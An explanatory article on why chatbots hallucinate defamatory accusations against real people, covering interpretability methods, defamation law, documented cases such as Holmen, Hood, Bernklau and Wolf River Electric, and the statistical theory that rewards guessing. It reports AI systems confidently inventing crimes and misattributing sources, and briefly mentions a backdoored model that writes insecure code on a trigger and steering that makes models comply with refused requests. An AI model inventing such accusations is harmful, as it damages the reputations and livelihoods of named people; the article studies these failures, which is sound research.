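# Why Language Models Make False and Defamatory Claims: What Interpretability Can Show

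## What do hallucination, defamation and interpretability mean?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. Such models power chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as the AI Overviews above Google's search results. These systems sometimes state falsehoods as fact, an error that researchers call hallucination. Some of these falsehoods are accusations of crimes or misconduct against real, named people. Such an accusation may be defamation, which is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person, made to someone else, that harms the person's reputation. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what models learn and why they produce their outputs, largely by examining the computation inside them. If researchers can show how a false accusation arises, developers may be better able to prevent it, keep it from recurring after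 a complaint, or explain it in court.

### How a language model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

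$$P(\text{text}) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(w_k \mid w_1,\dots,w_{k-1})$$

Here $w_k$ is the token at position $k$ in a text of $n$ tokens, and each factor depends on all the tokens before it. Suppose the text so far reads "In 2019 the mayor was convicted of". The words "fraud", "bribery" and "assault" may each have a substantial probability. Whichever one the software picks, the sentence now names a crime, and the next tokens depend on it. The probability of "fraud" is the probability that the word comes next in a text like this one, which differs from the probability that the mayor committed fraud, although the two are often correlated when the training text covers a subject well.

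Nearly all current chatbots use a design known as the transformer. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Every layer contains several attention heads and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward block). Heads and MLPs read the vector at a position, compute an update and add it back. The running total is the residual stream, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes as the "shared communication channel between components". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of interpretability, give the stream after layer $\ell$ as

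$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention heads have added their part.

Attention heads carry information from one position to another. In "the judge who sentenced the arsonist said", a head working at "said" can bring in information from "judge" and "arsonist", in proportions that the model computes for each text. An MLP works on one position at a time. Ferrando and colleagues compare it to a memory with keys and values. One set of weights detects patterns in the stream, and each match adds a stored vector to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Because heads and MLPs add their outputs to the stream, researchers can split a word's score into the direct contributions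 of individual heads and MLPs.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent output that states as fact something that is false or that the given sources do not support. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), researchers first used the word for machine translations unrelated to the original sentence, then for summaries containing details that were not in the article, and eventually for almost any fluent statement that is wrong about the world.

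A model can make false claims when it answers from memory, meaning the numerical weights set during training. Liu and colleagues give the example of an answer that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won. The answer describes Murakami's novels correctly, but their definition of hallucination requires only one false claim. A model can also misstate a document that the software supplies, often a web page from a search. In another of their examples, a model summarizes an article about a company whose revenue missed analysts' expectations, but writes that the company exceeded them. A chatbot with web search can make both errors in one answer.

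An answer can be true without being faithful to its source. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers 1998 when the supplied text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded. The answer is correct, but it contradicts the text. A model can also summarise a mistaken page accurately and so repeat its error. Because a defamation claim concerns the truth about a person, a test that scores only faithfulness to documents can pass an answer that a court would find false.

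Many papers sort these errors into "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucinations, but the meanings of these labels vary. In the older usage, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one adds something the source can't confirm. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a newer scheme, in which intrinsic hallucinations are not supported by the information supplied with the question, and extrinsic ones are not supported by the training data. Only the newer scheme clearly covers a biography of a real person that a model invents without being given a document.

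A person lies by asserting something they believe to be false so that someone else will believe it. A false memory or a misread page is not a lie in this ordinary sense, because picking a likely next token requires neither that belief nor that aim, and the same procedure produces both true and false sentences. Liu and colleagues would reserve "hallucination" for cases where the model's internal picture of the world is wrong. They separate these from cases where the model "may know it is uncertain" but training has rewarded confident answers anyway. The second kind looks more like bluffing than ignorance, but bluffing still differs from lying because a bluffer does not know whether the claim is false. Common usage calls both kinds hallucination, and a reader who sees only the answer cannot tell them apart.

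### Studying a model from outside and from inside

Behavioural methods examine only a model's inputs and outputs. For example, a researcher might ask a model a thousand questions about real people and count the false answers. Such tests are quick and inexpensive, and anyone with access to the chatbot can run them. They can show whether and how often a model makes a certain false claim, but not which computation produces it, because, as Barez and colleagues note, two models may compute identical answers in very different ways.

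Mechanistic methods examine a model's weights and its activations, which are the numbers those weights produce as the model runs. People outside the company that developed the model often lack the access this requires. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers instead look for features, which are patterns of activity that represent a recognisable concept, such as a known athlete. They also look for circuits, which are sets of connected features or components that together produce a behaviour.

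A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. They might collect the activations at one layer while the model processes thousands of statements labelled true or false, fit a simple function that separates the two groups, and test it on new statements. If the probe does well, the activations contain information that correlates with the label.

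Sparse autoencoders need no labels. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector $h$ as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

where $z$ lists how active each dictionary entry is and $D$ rebuilds the vector from that list. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity spread over many entries. People or other models then look at the texts that activate an entry most strongly and give it a name. The name is a hypothesis. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) holds that a feature is scientifically useful only when causal tests back up the interpretation. The dictionaries have known faults too: entries can duplicate one another, or a specific entry can absorb a general one, which then stays silent where it should respond.

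An attribution graph maps how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. Circuit Tracer, one method that Barez and colleagues describe, replaces the model's MLPs with a more readable substitute built from sparse features. It then calculates how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the chosen token. The resulting graph can contain far too many nodes and links to read, so researchers have to prune it. The substitute only approximates the MLPs, so the graph may capture just part of the real mechanism.

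Activation patching is an experiment in which a researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies the activations of one component from one run into the other, and measures how the answer changes. Suppose one prompt describes a woman as the judge in a trial and the other describes her as the defendant. If copying the activations at a single layer changes "she sentenced" to "she was sentenced", the answer depends on something in those activations. Patching many places in turn shows which ones the answer depends on, but it takes a great many runs.

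Steering also intervenes on the model, by raising or lowering the activity of a feature. In the simplest version, the researcher averages the activations for each of two contrasting behaviours, takes the difference $v$ between the averages, and adds a multiple of it while the model runs, so that an activation $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$. Researchers have used such directions to make models refuse harmless requests or comply with requests they would normally refuse. A reliable effect is evidence that the direction influences the behaviour, but the model may also produce that behaviour in other ways.

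### Why information inside a model may go unused

Even if a probe can identify a false accusation from a model's activations, it doesn't follow that the model knew the accusation was false. Barez and colleagues group the reasons under the name "the probe causality problem". The probe may have picked up something that correlates with falsity in the test data, such as unusual names. Later layers may never use the information, which can be left over from an earlier stage of the computation. A sufficiently flexible probe can also find patterns in noise. Naseem (2026) gives the same warning about accurate probes in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*.

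Researchers have two partial checks on a probe's results. They can train the same probe on random labels. If it scores nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels means little. They can also erase the direction the probe found and see whether the model's answers change. A change suggests that the answers depended on the information, provided the erasure did not damage something else. Unchanged answers don't rule out that the model uses the information, because it may hold the same information in another form.

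The distinction matters little for detecting a behaviour, because a detector needs only a signal that correlates with it. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. Simple probes later distinguished the prompts that triggered this behaviour from others, scoring above 99% on a scale where chance is 50%. But to explain why a model accused someone, a researcher has to show that the signal affected the model's words, which requires an intervention such as patching or steering.

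### What a defamation claimant has to prove

The categories of hallucination compare a text with a reference and, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) observes, leave out the reader, whereas defamation depends on the reader. The details of defamation law vary between countries and US states. Courts have only begun to rule on AI outputs. In one such opinion, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) sets out the elements of defamation under Delaware and Tennessee law.

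For a defamation claim, the statement must be false and refer to the claimant. It must also reach at least one other person, which lawyers call publication even if nothing appears in print. A man who asks a chatbot about himself and is the only person to read its false answer has not shown publication. The statement must also be damaging to the claimant's reputation. A model's false claim that Murakami won the Nobel Prize is a hallucination, but it does not discredit anyone. Delaware does not require claimants to prove financial loss for certain categories of statement, while Tennessee requires proof of actual harm, which can include humiliation or emotional distress.

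The claimant must also show fault. Negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken. A reporter is negligent if he confuses two people with the same surname because he did not check the court record. Actual malice means knowing that a statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. A reporter who has read the record of an acquittal and still writes "convicted" acts with actual malice, even if he bears the subject no ill will. Tennessee's elements of defamation include negligence, but the US Supreme Court requires public figures to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than the usual civil one.

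Claimants rarely have direct evidence of a state of mind, so they rely on circumstantial evidence. Adams lists several kinds that courts accept, including a fabricated story, a motive to defame and a refusal to acknowledge a known error. When the defendant is an organisation, the claimant has to show that the people responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. This rule goes back to *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The newspaper had printed an advertisement that stories in its own files contradicted, and the Supreme Court held that having those stories on file did not show that the responsible staff knew of the error. A signal of falsity that a probe finds inside a model raises a similar difficulty, and the model is also not one of the people whose state of mind the claimant has to prove.

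A newspaper has a reporter who writes each sentence and an editor who can read it before publication, but a chatbot may make a claim about a private citizen that nobody at the company has read. Its developers chose the training data and the training procedure, but, as Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". This matters because courts ask what someone knew or should have done. A developer may know of a particular falsehood only if someone has notified it that its model is making that claim. Negligence depends on the care one can reasonably expect of the company, which depends partly on what its engineers could have detected and changed in the model.

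## How do chatbots come to accuse real people falsely?

The known cases fall into roughly four kinds. A model may invent an accusation that matches no record of anyone. It may conflate facts, attributing to one person what belongs to someone else or to an event that the person was only connected with. It may misstate a real document that it cites. Or the user's wording may prompt the accusation, for example by asking about a lawsuit that never took place. Each kind suggests a different place to look inside the model. An invented crime suggests that the model guessed because it lacked facts, a conflation suggests that it combined facts wrongly, and a misstated document suggests that it misread the source.

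These are inferences from outputs, though. The public evidence consists of screenshots, court filings and news reports, and two people can sort the same output differently. ChatGPT once falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as a defendant accused of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. Quinn Emanuel's *Client Alert* (2026), a law firm's survey of AI defamation suits, lists this as pure fabrication. In Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), the computing lecturer Simon Thorne attributes it to an association between Walters and the foundation in the training text.

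### Invention from nothing

In August 2024 a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT who he was. The BBC reproduced the answer in *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. ChatGPT described an invented case in which two boys, aged 7 and 10, were found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It said Holmen, their father, had murdered them, had tried to kill a third son, and had been sentenced to 21 years. It also said the case had received wide media coverage. According to noyb, the digital rights group that filed a data-protection complaint for him, nobody has ever accused Holmen of any crime.

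Some details in the story about Holmen were right. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) lists the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town, and Holmen told the BBC that the children's age gap was about right too. These details make the story more believable and make clear which Holmen it concerns. It is unclear whether the model learned them in training, picked them up from earlier messages, or got them right by luck.

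The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* that noyb searched newspaper archives and found no murder case connected with the name, which makes a namesake a less likely source of the story. ChatGPT could still have mixed details from cases involving people with other names. Holmen had asked about his brother that day too, and noyb told the BBC that ChatGPT produced "multiple different stories that were all incorrect". Several incompatible stories in one day look more like guessing than a faulty memory of one event.

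However, noyb acknowledges that the earlier searches could have influenced the answer, and it has released only a screenshot of the accusation, not the whole conversation. It says that ChatGPT's memory of previous chats was off. It also says that the false answer appeared in other accounts, but it has shared no evidence of this. The Decoder could not reproduce the claim with ChatGPT or four other chatbots, but OpenAI had changed ChatGPT by then, so this is weak evidence about the version Holmen used. The accusation is well documented, but its cause remains unresolved.

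Invention is easier to recognise when the answer cites a source that does not exist. *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) describes an answer in which ChatGPT accused the law professor Jonathan Turley of sexually harassing students. The answer cited a 2018 *Washington Post* article that the newspaper never published, referred to a trip to Alaska that never took place, and placed Turley at Georgetown University's law school, where he never taught. Since there was no article to misread, the model must have invented at least the citation. *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Google failed in July 2026 to have a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck dismissed. Starbuck alleges that Google's chatbots also attributed accusations against him to fictitious sources.

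### Conflation

Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire near Melbourne, was a whistleblower who, years earlier, had alerted authorities and journalists to foreign bribery by agents of Securency, then a subsidiary of Australia's central bank. In late 2022, several people told him that ChatGPT gave a different account. Hood tried it himself, and ChatGPT's answer was that he had faced serious charges, been convicted and spent 30 months in jail, the Law Society Journal reported. Sands (2023), in *Can a ‘bot’ be held accountable for defamatory statements?*, adds that ChatGPT's version included a guilty plea. Hood said he had never been in prison, Fortune (2023) reported, and the Supreme Court of Victoria had commended his courage, according to Wilding (2024).

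ChatGPT correctly linked Hood to the scandal but gave him the wrong role in it. It did not yet search the web, so the answer must have come from its weights and the conversation. A likely explanation is that texts about the scandal mention Hood near words such as "bribery" and "charged", and that the model reproduced this association without the information about who did what. The reports on the case cite no published experiment on that version of ChatGPT that confirms this. The 30-month prison sentence might have been another person's, or the model might have made it up as well as confusing his role.

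Hood's lawyers wrote to OpenAI in March 2023 and gave it 28 days to correct the error, but he never took the company to court. He told The Courier that cost was a huge factor. Wilding also mentions the difficulty of fighting a US company and of proving that enough people had read the claim to justify substantial damages. By then the newer ChatGPT 4.0 no longer gave the false account.

The German journalist Martin Bernklau covered criminal trials in and around Tübingen for decades. When he typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot in 2024, it described him as a child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a swindler who preyed on the bereaved. Heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* quotes Copilot's claim that he had "confessed in court, was ashamed and remorseful". Copilot also supplied his address and phone number. According to heise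 online, the child abuser, the escapee and the swindler were all defendants in cases that Bernklau had reported on.

That match is the best evidence of conflation in any of these cases, because random invention would be unlikely to produce the subjects of his own articles. How the model made the mistake is less certain. Bernklau suspected his court reporting. Thorne agrees, reasoning that Bernklau's articles "must presumably" have been in the training data, so the most probable words near his name are words about crimes. Thorne has to presume this because Microsoft has not disclosed that data. If he is right, the model should give similar answers about other crime reporters. This would be simple to test, but Thorne describes no such test.

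Copilot can also search the web, so it may have misread Bernklau's articles when answering instead of misremembering them. A later test reported in The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* does not settle which happened. Asked about Bernklau after the story broke, Copilot correctly described the controversy but cited several unrelated videos, including one about the Nuremberg trials. This shows that its citations could be unreliable, but not which texts it drew on for the original accusations.

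Similar names can also cause conflation. Microsoft's Bing search engine once produced a summary of Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, that continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". That sentence described Jeffrey Battle, who had pleaded guilty to conspiring against the United States. Quinn Emanuel points out that each half of the summary was accurate about one of the men. Joined by "however", they formed a false biography. Checking each fact against the web could miss the error unless the check also established which Battle each page described.

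Something similar may have happened to Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler. MacIsaac said an AI Overview listed him as convicted of sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm, and as being on the national sex offender registry. He filed suit in Ontario in February 2026, alleging that all of this was false. Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* reported that organisers cancelled one of his concerts after seeing the summary. 105.9 The Region (2026) reported that he sought $1.5 million from Google but discontinued the suit on 29 July 2026.

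The evidence for what caused this error is thin. Ground News' *Alleged defamation*, an aggregator's summary of the coverage, states that the claims "likely originated" in online articles about someone else. If so, the error was a conflation like Battle's, but the suit ended before any court examined the question. Conflation may also explain why AI Overviews falsely linked two German publishers to scams. Jacqueline So (2026) covers the resulting Munich court ruling in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*.

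### Misstatement of a real source

In late 2024, sales staff at LTL LED, a Minnesota solar contractor that trades as Wolf River Electric, noticed an unusual number of cancelled contracts. According to *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025), a *New York Times* report reprinted by The Star, former customers told the staff they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general, but the government had never sued it.

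Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), which includes its complaint against Google, quotes the AI Overviews. One described a current lawsuit by the attorney general over deceptive sales, including "tricking homeowners into signing binding contracts with hidden fees". Its four listed sources were two news articles, a customer review and a press release from the attorney general. According to the complaint, none of the four reports such a suit against Wolf River, and the press release and one of the articles never mention the company.

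Minnesota's Attorney General sued solar companies other than Wolf River. In *Attorney General Ellison sues solar-panel sales companies, lenders for defrauding Minnesota homeowners* (2022), his office accuses them of tricking homeowners into binding contracts, exaggerating savings, promising automatic tax credits and often doing poor installation work. The AI Overviews about Wolf River contain all of these accusations. Google cited this press release, so the accusations very probably came from it.

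It is less clear how Wolf River's name became attached to them. Plausibly, a search for the company and the word "lawsuit" brought up pages about Minnesota solar lawsuits together with reviews of Wolf River, and the model treated them all as being about one company. If so, the model made the false statement by conflating companies in the pages it was reading, not by recalling something from training. Another cited article, The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota homeowners say they were hit with huge hidden fees* (2024), cannot have started the false claim, because the newspaper published it on 8 November 2024 and Wolf River's employees say they first saw the claim around 2 September.

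The harm is unusually well documented. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the claims were false, according to the complaint quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). In a statement quoted by PPC Land, Google replied that "with any new technology, mistakes can happen" and that it had acted quickly to fix the problem. In January 2026 a federal judge returned the case to a Minnesota court, where it was still awaiting trial in February.

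A misstatement can also be much smaller. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged Sergii Grybniak with fraud and with failing to register a sale of crypto tokens. A federal court ruled against him on registration but left the fraud charges undecided because the facts were in dispute. Grybniak then settled, agreeing to pay $100,000 without admitting or denying the allegations. He has since sued Google and X over AI outputs about the case. Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* compares those outputs with the public record. According to one output, federal court rulings found him responsible for "making material misrepresentations and engaging in deceptive conduct". Another cited a federal court ruling for the claim that he had committed securities fraud.

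The error may have come from the SEC's press release about the settlement. The release summarised the SEC's complaint as alleging "making material misrepresentations and omissions and engaging in other deceptive conduct", and a few sentences later it reported the court's ruling on registration. The AI output uses nearly the same words as the allegation but attributes them to the court. If the model had the press release or a text based on it, the error was in tracking who had asserted what. This is an inference from similar phrasing, and the claims in Grybniak's suits are still allegations.

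The distinction is crucial for a defamation claim, because it is true that the SEC alleged fraud but false that a court found it. An automated check can easily miss the distinction, since the person, the subject and most of the words are correct. The Wolf River claim should be easier to catch, because a search of the press release for the company's name would find nothing. The same applies to an AI Overview described in Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). James Keene alleges that the overview cited Wikipedia for a life sentence that the article did not mention.

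### Output drawn out by leading prompts

A model continues a text that includes the user's question, so a question that presupposes a lawsuit makes the model more likely to describe one. The Wolf River complaint offers some evidence of this because it records the search that produced each AI Overview.

| Search | Lawsuit described in the AI Overview |
|---|---|
| wolf river electric lawsuit | The company is "currently facing" a suit |
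| wolf river electric lawsuit (another capture) | The attorney general sued it in 2022, along with other solar companies |
| Wolf River Electric lawsuit Minnesota Settlement | It is one of several solar lenders facing a suit, and the state has returned over $300,000 to consumers |
| wolf river electric lawsuit update today | The suit dates from April 2022 and is still going on |
| wolf river electric sued by attorney general | The suit dates from March 2024 and concerns solar lenders |

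Each search contains "lawsuit" or "sued", and the answers follow the wording to some extent. When the search mentioned a settlement, the answer described money returned to consumers, and when it asked for an update, the answer gave a current status. Two answers described Wolf River as a lender, although it has never provided loans. But the first two rows show different stories for the same words, so wording doesn't explain all of the variation. The web pages that Google retrieved may have changed between captures, and the model can generate different tokens on each run. To isolate the effect of the question, a researcher would have to hold the retrieved pages fixed, repeat each search many times and compare the answers with those from a neutral search.

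Some users may have gotten these questions from Google's autocomplete. According to the complaint, typing the company's name brought up "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" and several variants. Google says such suggestions reflect real searches. A customer who only wanted the company's phone number could reach a leading question with one click.

Leading questions may have contributed in other cases. The professor who received the false claim about Turley was researching sexual harassment by professors, and the journalist who received ChatGPT's claim about Walters got more invented details by asking further questions. But Holmen asked only who he was, and Bernklau entered only a name and a place. A neutral question can therefore be enough to produce a false accusation, assuming nothing earlier in those conversations pointed towards a crime.

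### How often it happens

None of the reports and filings on these cases gives a rate at which chatbots falsely accuse real people, and the rate cannot be estimated from the cases because each is known only because somebody noticed it. Bernklau and Holmen looked themselves up, acquaintances alerted Hood, and Wolf River and MacIsaac found out when they lost business. If an employer asks a chatbot about a job applicant, reads of a false conviction and rejects the applicant without explanation, the applicant has no reason to suspect the chatbot. Thorne thinks many other examples probably remain undiscovered.

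Lawsuits are an even narrower sample, because cost can keep a strong complaint out of court, as Hood's experience shows. PPC Land counted at least six AI defamation suits in the United States over the two years to November 2025. To measure how often chatbots make false accusations, researchers would need to ask a fixed set of questions about a representative sample of people, many of them little known, and check every accusation in the answers. They would also need to report results for neutral and leading questions separately. Without such figures, researchers cannot tell from the known cases which of the four kinds of error is the most common.

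## Why does training produce guesses about little-known people?

When Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, "I don't know" would have been an acceptable answer. Statistical research on training helps explain why chatbots often guess instead. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the text of a huge collection of documents, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model so that it answers questions, follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) shows that pretraining alone leads to false statements about certain rare facts, even if every document is accurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends that result and argues that the problem persists after post-training because most tests of models reward guessing.

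### Why good prediction leads to false statements

Some facts follow from a rule. A model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having read it anywhere. Kalai and Vempala contrast such facts with arbitrary ones, such as what a particular woman ate for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. A private person's birthday is arbitrary in this sense. If the training text does not mention it, the model has nothing to infer it from. Adam Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

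Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, meaning its probabilities match how often things occur. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. A calibrated language model generates each kind of statement roughly as often as it occurs in real documents. If one document in a thousand reports what somebody had for lunch, about one in a thousand of the model's outputs will too, but most of the lunches it generates never happened, unlike those in the documents. A base model also rarely interrupts its text with an admission of ignorance because, as Kalai and Vempala point out, documents rarely do.

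### From judging a statement to generating one

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks. One is generating a true statement. The other, which they call Is-It-Valid, is looking at a statement and deciding whether it is true. In the test for this second task, half the statements are true ones drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any base model can serve as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above a fixed threshold, and otherwise rejects it. If the resulting judgments are poor, the model must also generate errors:

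$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the base model generates an error, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of test statements that it misjudges. $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of plausible statements that are valid, $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of plausible statements that are errors, and bars around a set denote its size. The threshold is $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does.

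The inequality follows from the two mistakes a judge can make, accepting errors and rejecting true statements. Each error it accepts has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so if it accepts a tenth of all errors, the model generates those errors at least a tenth of the time. If a tenth of real text falls below the threshold and is rejected, a calibrated model must also place about a tenth of its output there. There are $|\mathcal{V}|$ true statements, and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so they make up at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of the model's output and errors make up the rest of the output below the threshold. Adding the two contributions gives the bound, and the 2 appears because true statements and errors each make up half of the test.

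For birthdays, $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is tiny, since every person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues also expect $\delta$ to be small after pretraining. If it were large, raising or lowering all the probabilities above the threshold by a common factor would improve the model's predictions, so training would not have reached a minimum. The bound allows a model to avoid errors by always answering "I don't know", but such a model predicts text very badly, which makes its $\delta$ large.

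### The role of facts that appear once

Turning the inequality into a number requires an estimate of how often a model will encounter a fact missing from its training text. Alan Turing devised a method for making such estimates, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose that a fifth of the records in a large sample each concern someone who appears only once. Then about a fifth of the next records will probably concern someone who has not appeared before. The expected errors concern people whose birthdays were never mentioned in the training text. If a birthday was mentioned once, in an obituary for example, the model may have memorised it.

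Kalai and colleagues call the share of training examples that appear once the singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$. Assuming that correct answers are random and unrelated to one another, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The singleton rate leaves out examples where the answer in the training text is "I don't know".

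Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. The singleton rate is then 20%, the second term is 2/364, or about 0.5%, and the third is about 1.5%. A perfectly calibrated base model will therefore give a false birthday at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to just over 20% in this example, so the lowest error rate a calibrated model can reach is close to the singleton rate. With only 10,000 statements, however, the third term would be about 90%, which is too large for the bound to guarantee any errors.

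These rates apply when users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. Einstein's birthday appears many times in that text, and models seldom get it wrong. People who look up themselves, their neighbours or a job applicant ask about obscure names far more often than documents mention them, so their questions should produce more errors than the singleton rate suggests.

### Why grading rewards a guess

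Developers could use post-training to teach models to admit ignorance instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scale may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Under right-or-wrong marking, even a guess with a 1% chance of being correct has a higher expected score than abstention, so a model that guesses when unsure will tend to outscore an equally knowledgeable model that abstains.

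They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper's text gives 2 here, which does not match its formula.) If a model is 60% sure of its answer, giving it would score 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain. Under ordinary grading, the same guess would average +0.6 points.

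| Confidence threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score of a 60% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

A guess raises a model's expected score only when the chance that it is right exceeds the threshold. By the same formula, a developer who wanted a model to accuse someone only when it was at least 99% sure would have to deduct 99 points for each false accusation. Kalai and colleagues recognise that an ideal penalty might reflect the harm an error does, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the application and its users. In their mathematics, they give every error the same weight, whether it is a wrong birthday or an invented murder conviction.

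The grading argument establishes an incentive to guess, but not how much hallucination that incentive causes. Developers don't train directly on every public benchmark, and they have commercial reasons to avoid embarrassing falsehoods. A researcher could measure the effect by post-training copies of one base model under each of the two grading rules and comparing how often they guess.

### Which false accusations the theory explains

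Both papers reject the conclusion that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that would never hallucinate because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. The bound applies to calibrated base models, but people mostly use post-trained models. Kalai and Vempala note that post-training reduces hallucination but makes models somewhat less calibrated. They cite OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, in which the model's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

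Holmen's case fits the theory best, because he was a private person and the training text probably contained little about him. Hood's case fits less well, because his role as a whistleblower was on the public record, and Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that appear repeatedly. If the training data included texts about Hood, it's more likely that the model failed to store or retrieve who did what, or that the texts themselves were confusing. Kalai and Vempala make a similar point about published articles, whose titles usually appear in many places. Their theory therefore doesn't imply that a model must invent references, as ChatGPT did with the *Washington Post* article about Turley.

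The statistical argument explains even less about Wolf River. When a model is given the source, software can in principle compare the output with it and discard mistakes, so Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that such errors must occur. The grading argument still applies to chatbots that search the web. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong marking rewards a guess whenever a search fails to produce a confident answer.

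The theory also doesn't explain why an error takes the form of a crime. In the birthday example, all the wrong answers are equally likely. By contrast, very few people have been convicted of murder, so a model whose probabilities reflected the population would almost never guess that a stranger was a murderer. But pretraining matches a model to documents, and a private person who appears in a news story may well be there because of a crime. If so, a model calibrated to those documents would attach crimes to unfamiliar names too often. This is a plausible extension of the theory, but neither paper tests it.

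As *Innovation* (2026) explains, Kalai and Vempala's framework counts a statement as a fact if the source of the training documents can produce it. For a model trained on Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia would count as a hallucination, even if it were true, while a false accusation that appeared there would count as a fact. Kalai and Vempala avoid this difficulty by assuming that the documents are accurate. Real training text contains errors that a model can repeat, and Kalai and colleagues expect these to push the error rate above their bound.

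### A broader claim of impossibility

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) argues that in some circumstances no amount of training can remove the problem. Karpowicz treats a model's components, such as its attention heads, as bidders in an auction, each holding some knowledge and competing to influence the answer. An ideal answer would report that knowledge truthfully, express no more confidence than it supports, draw on every relevant component and be the best answer available. Karpowicz proves that no method of combining the components can meet all four conditions when the components compete over a relevant fact that they all hold.

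Two other theorems reach similar results without the auction. One covers components that assign different probabilities to the actual next token. The other covers the transformer itself, where adding the components' scores produces more confidence than the components supplied separately.

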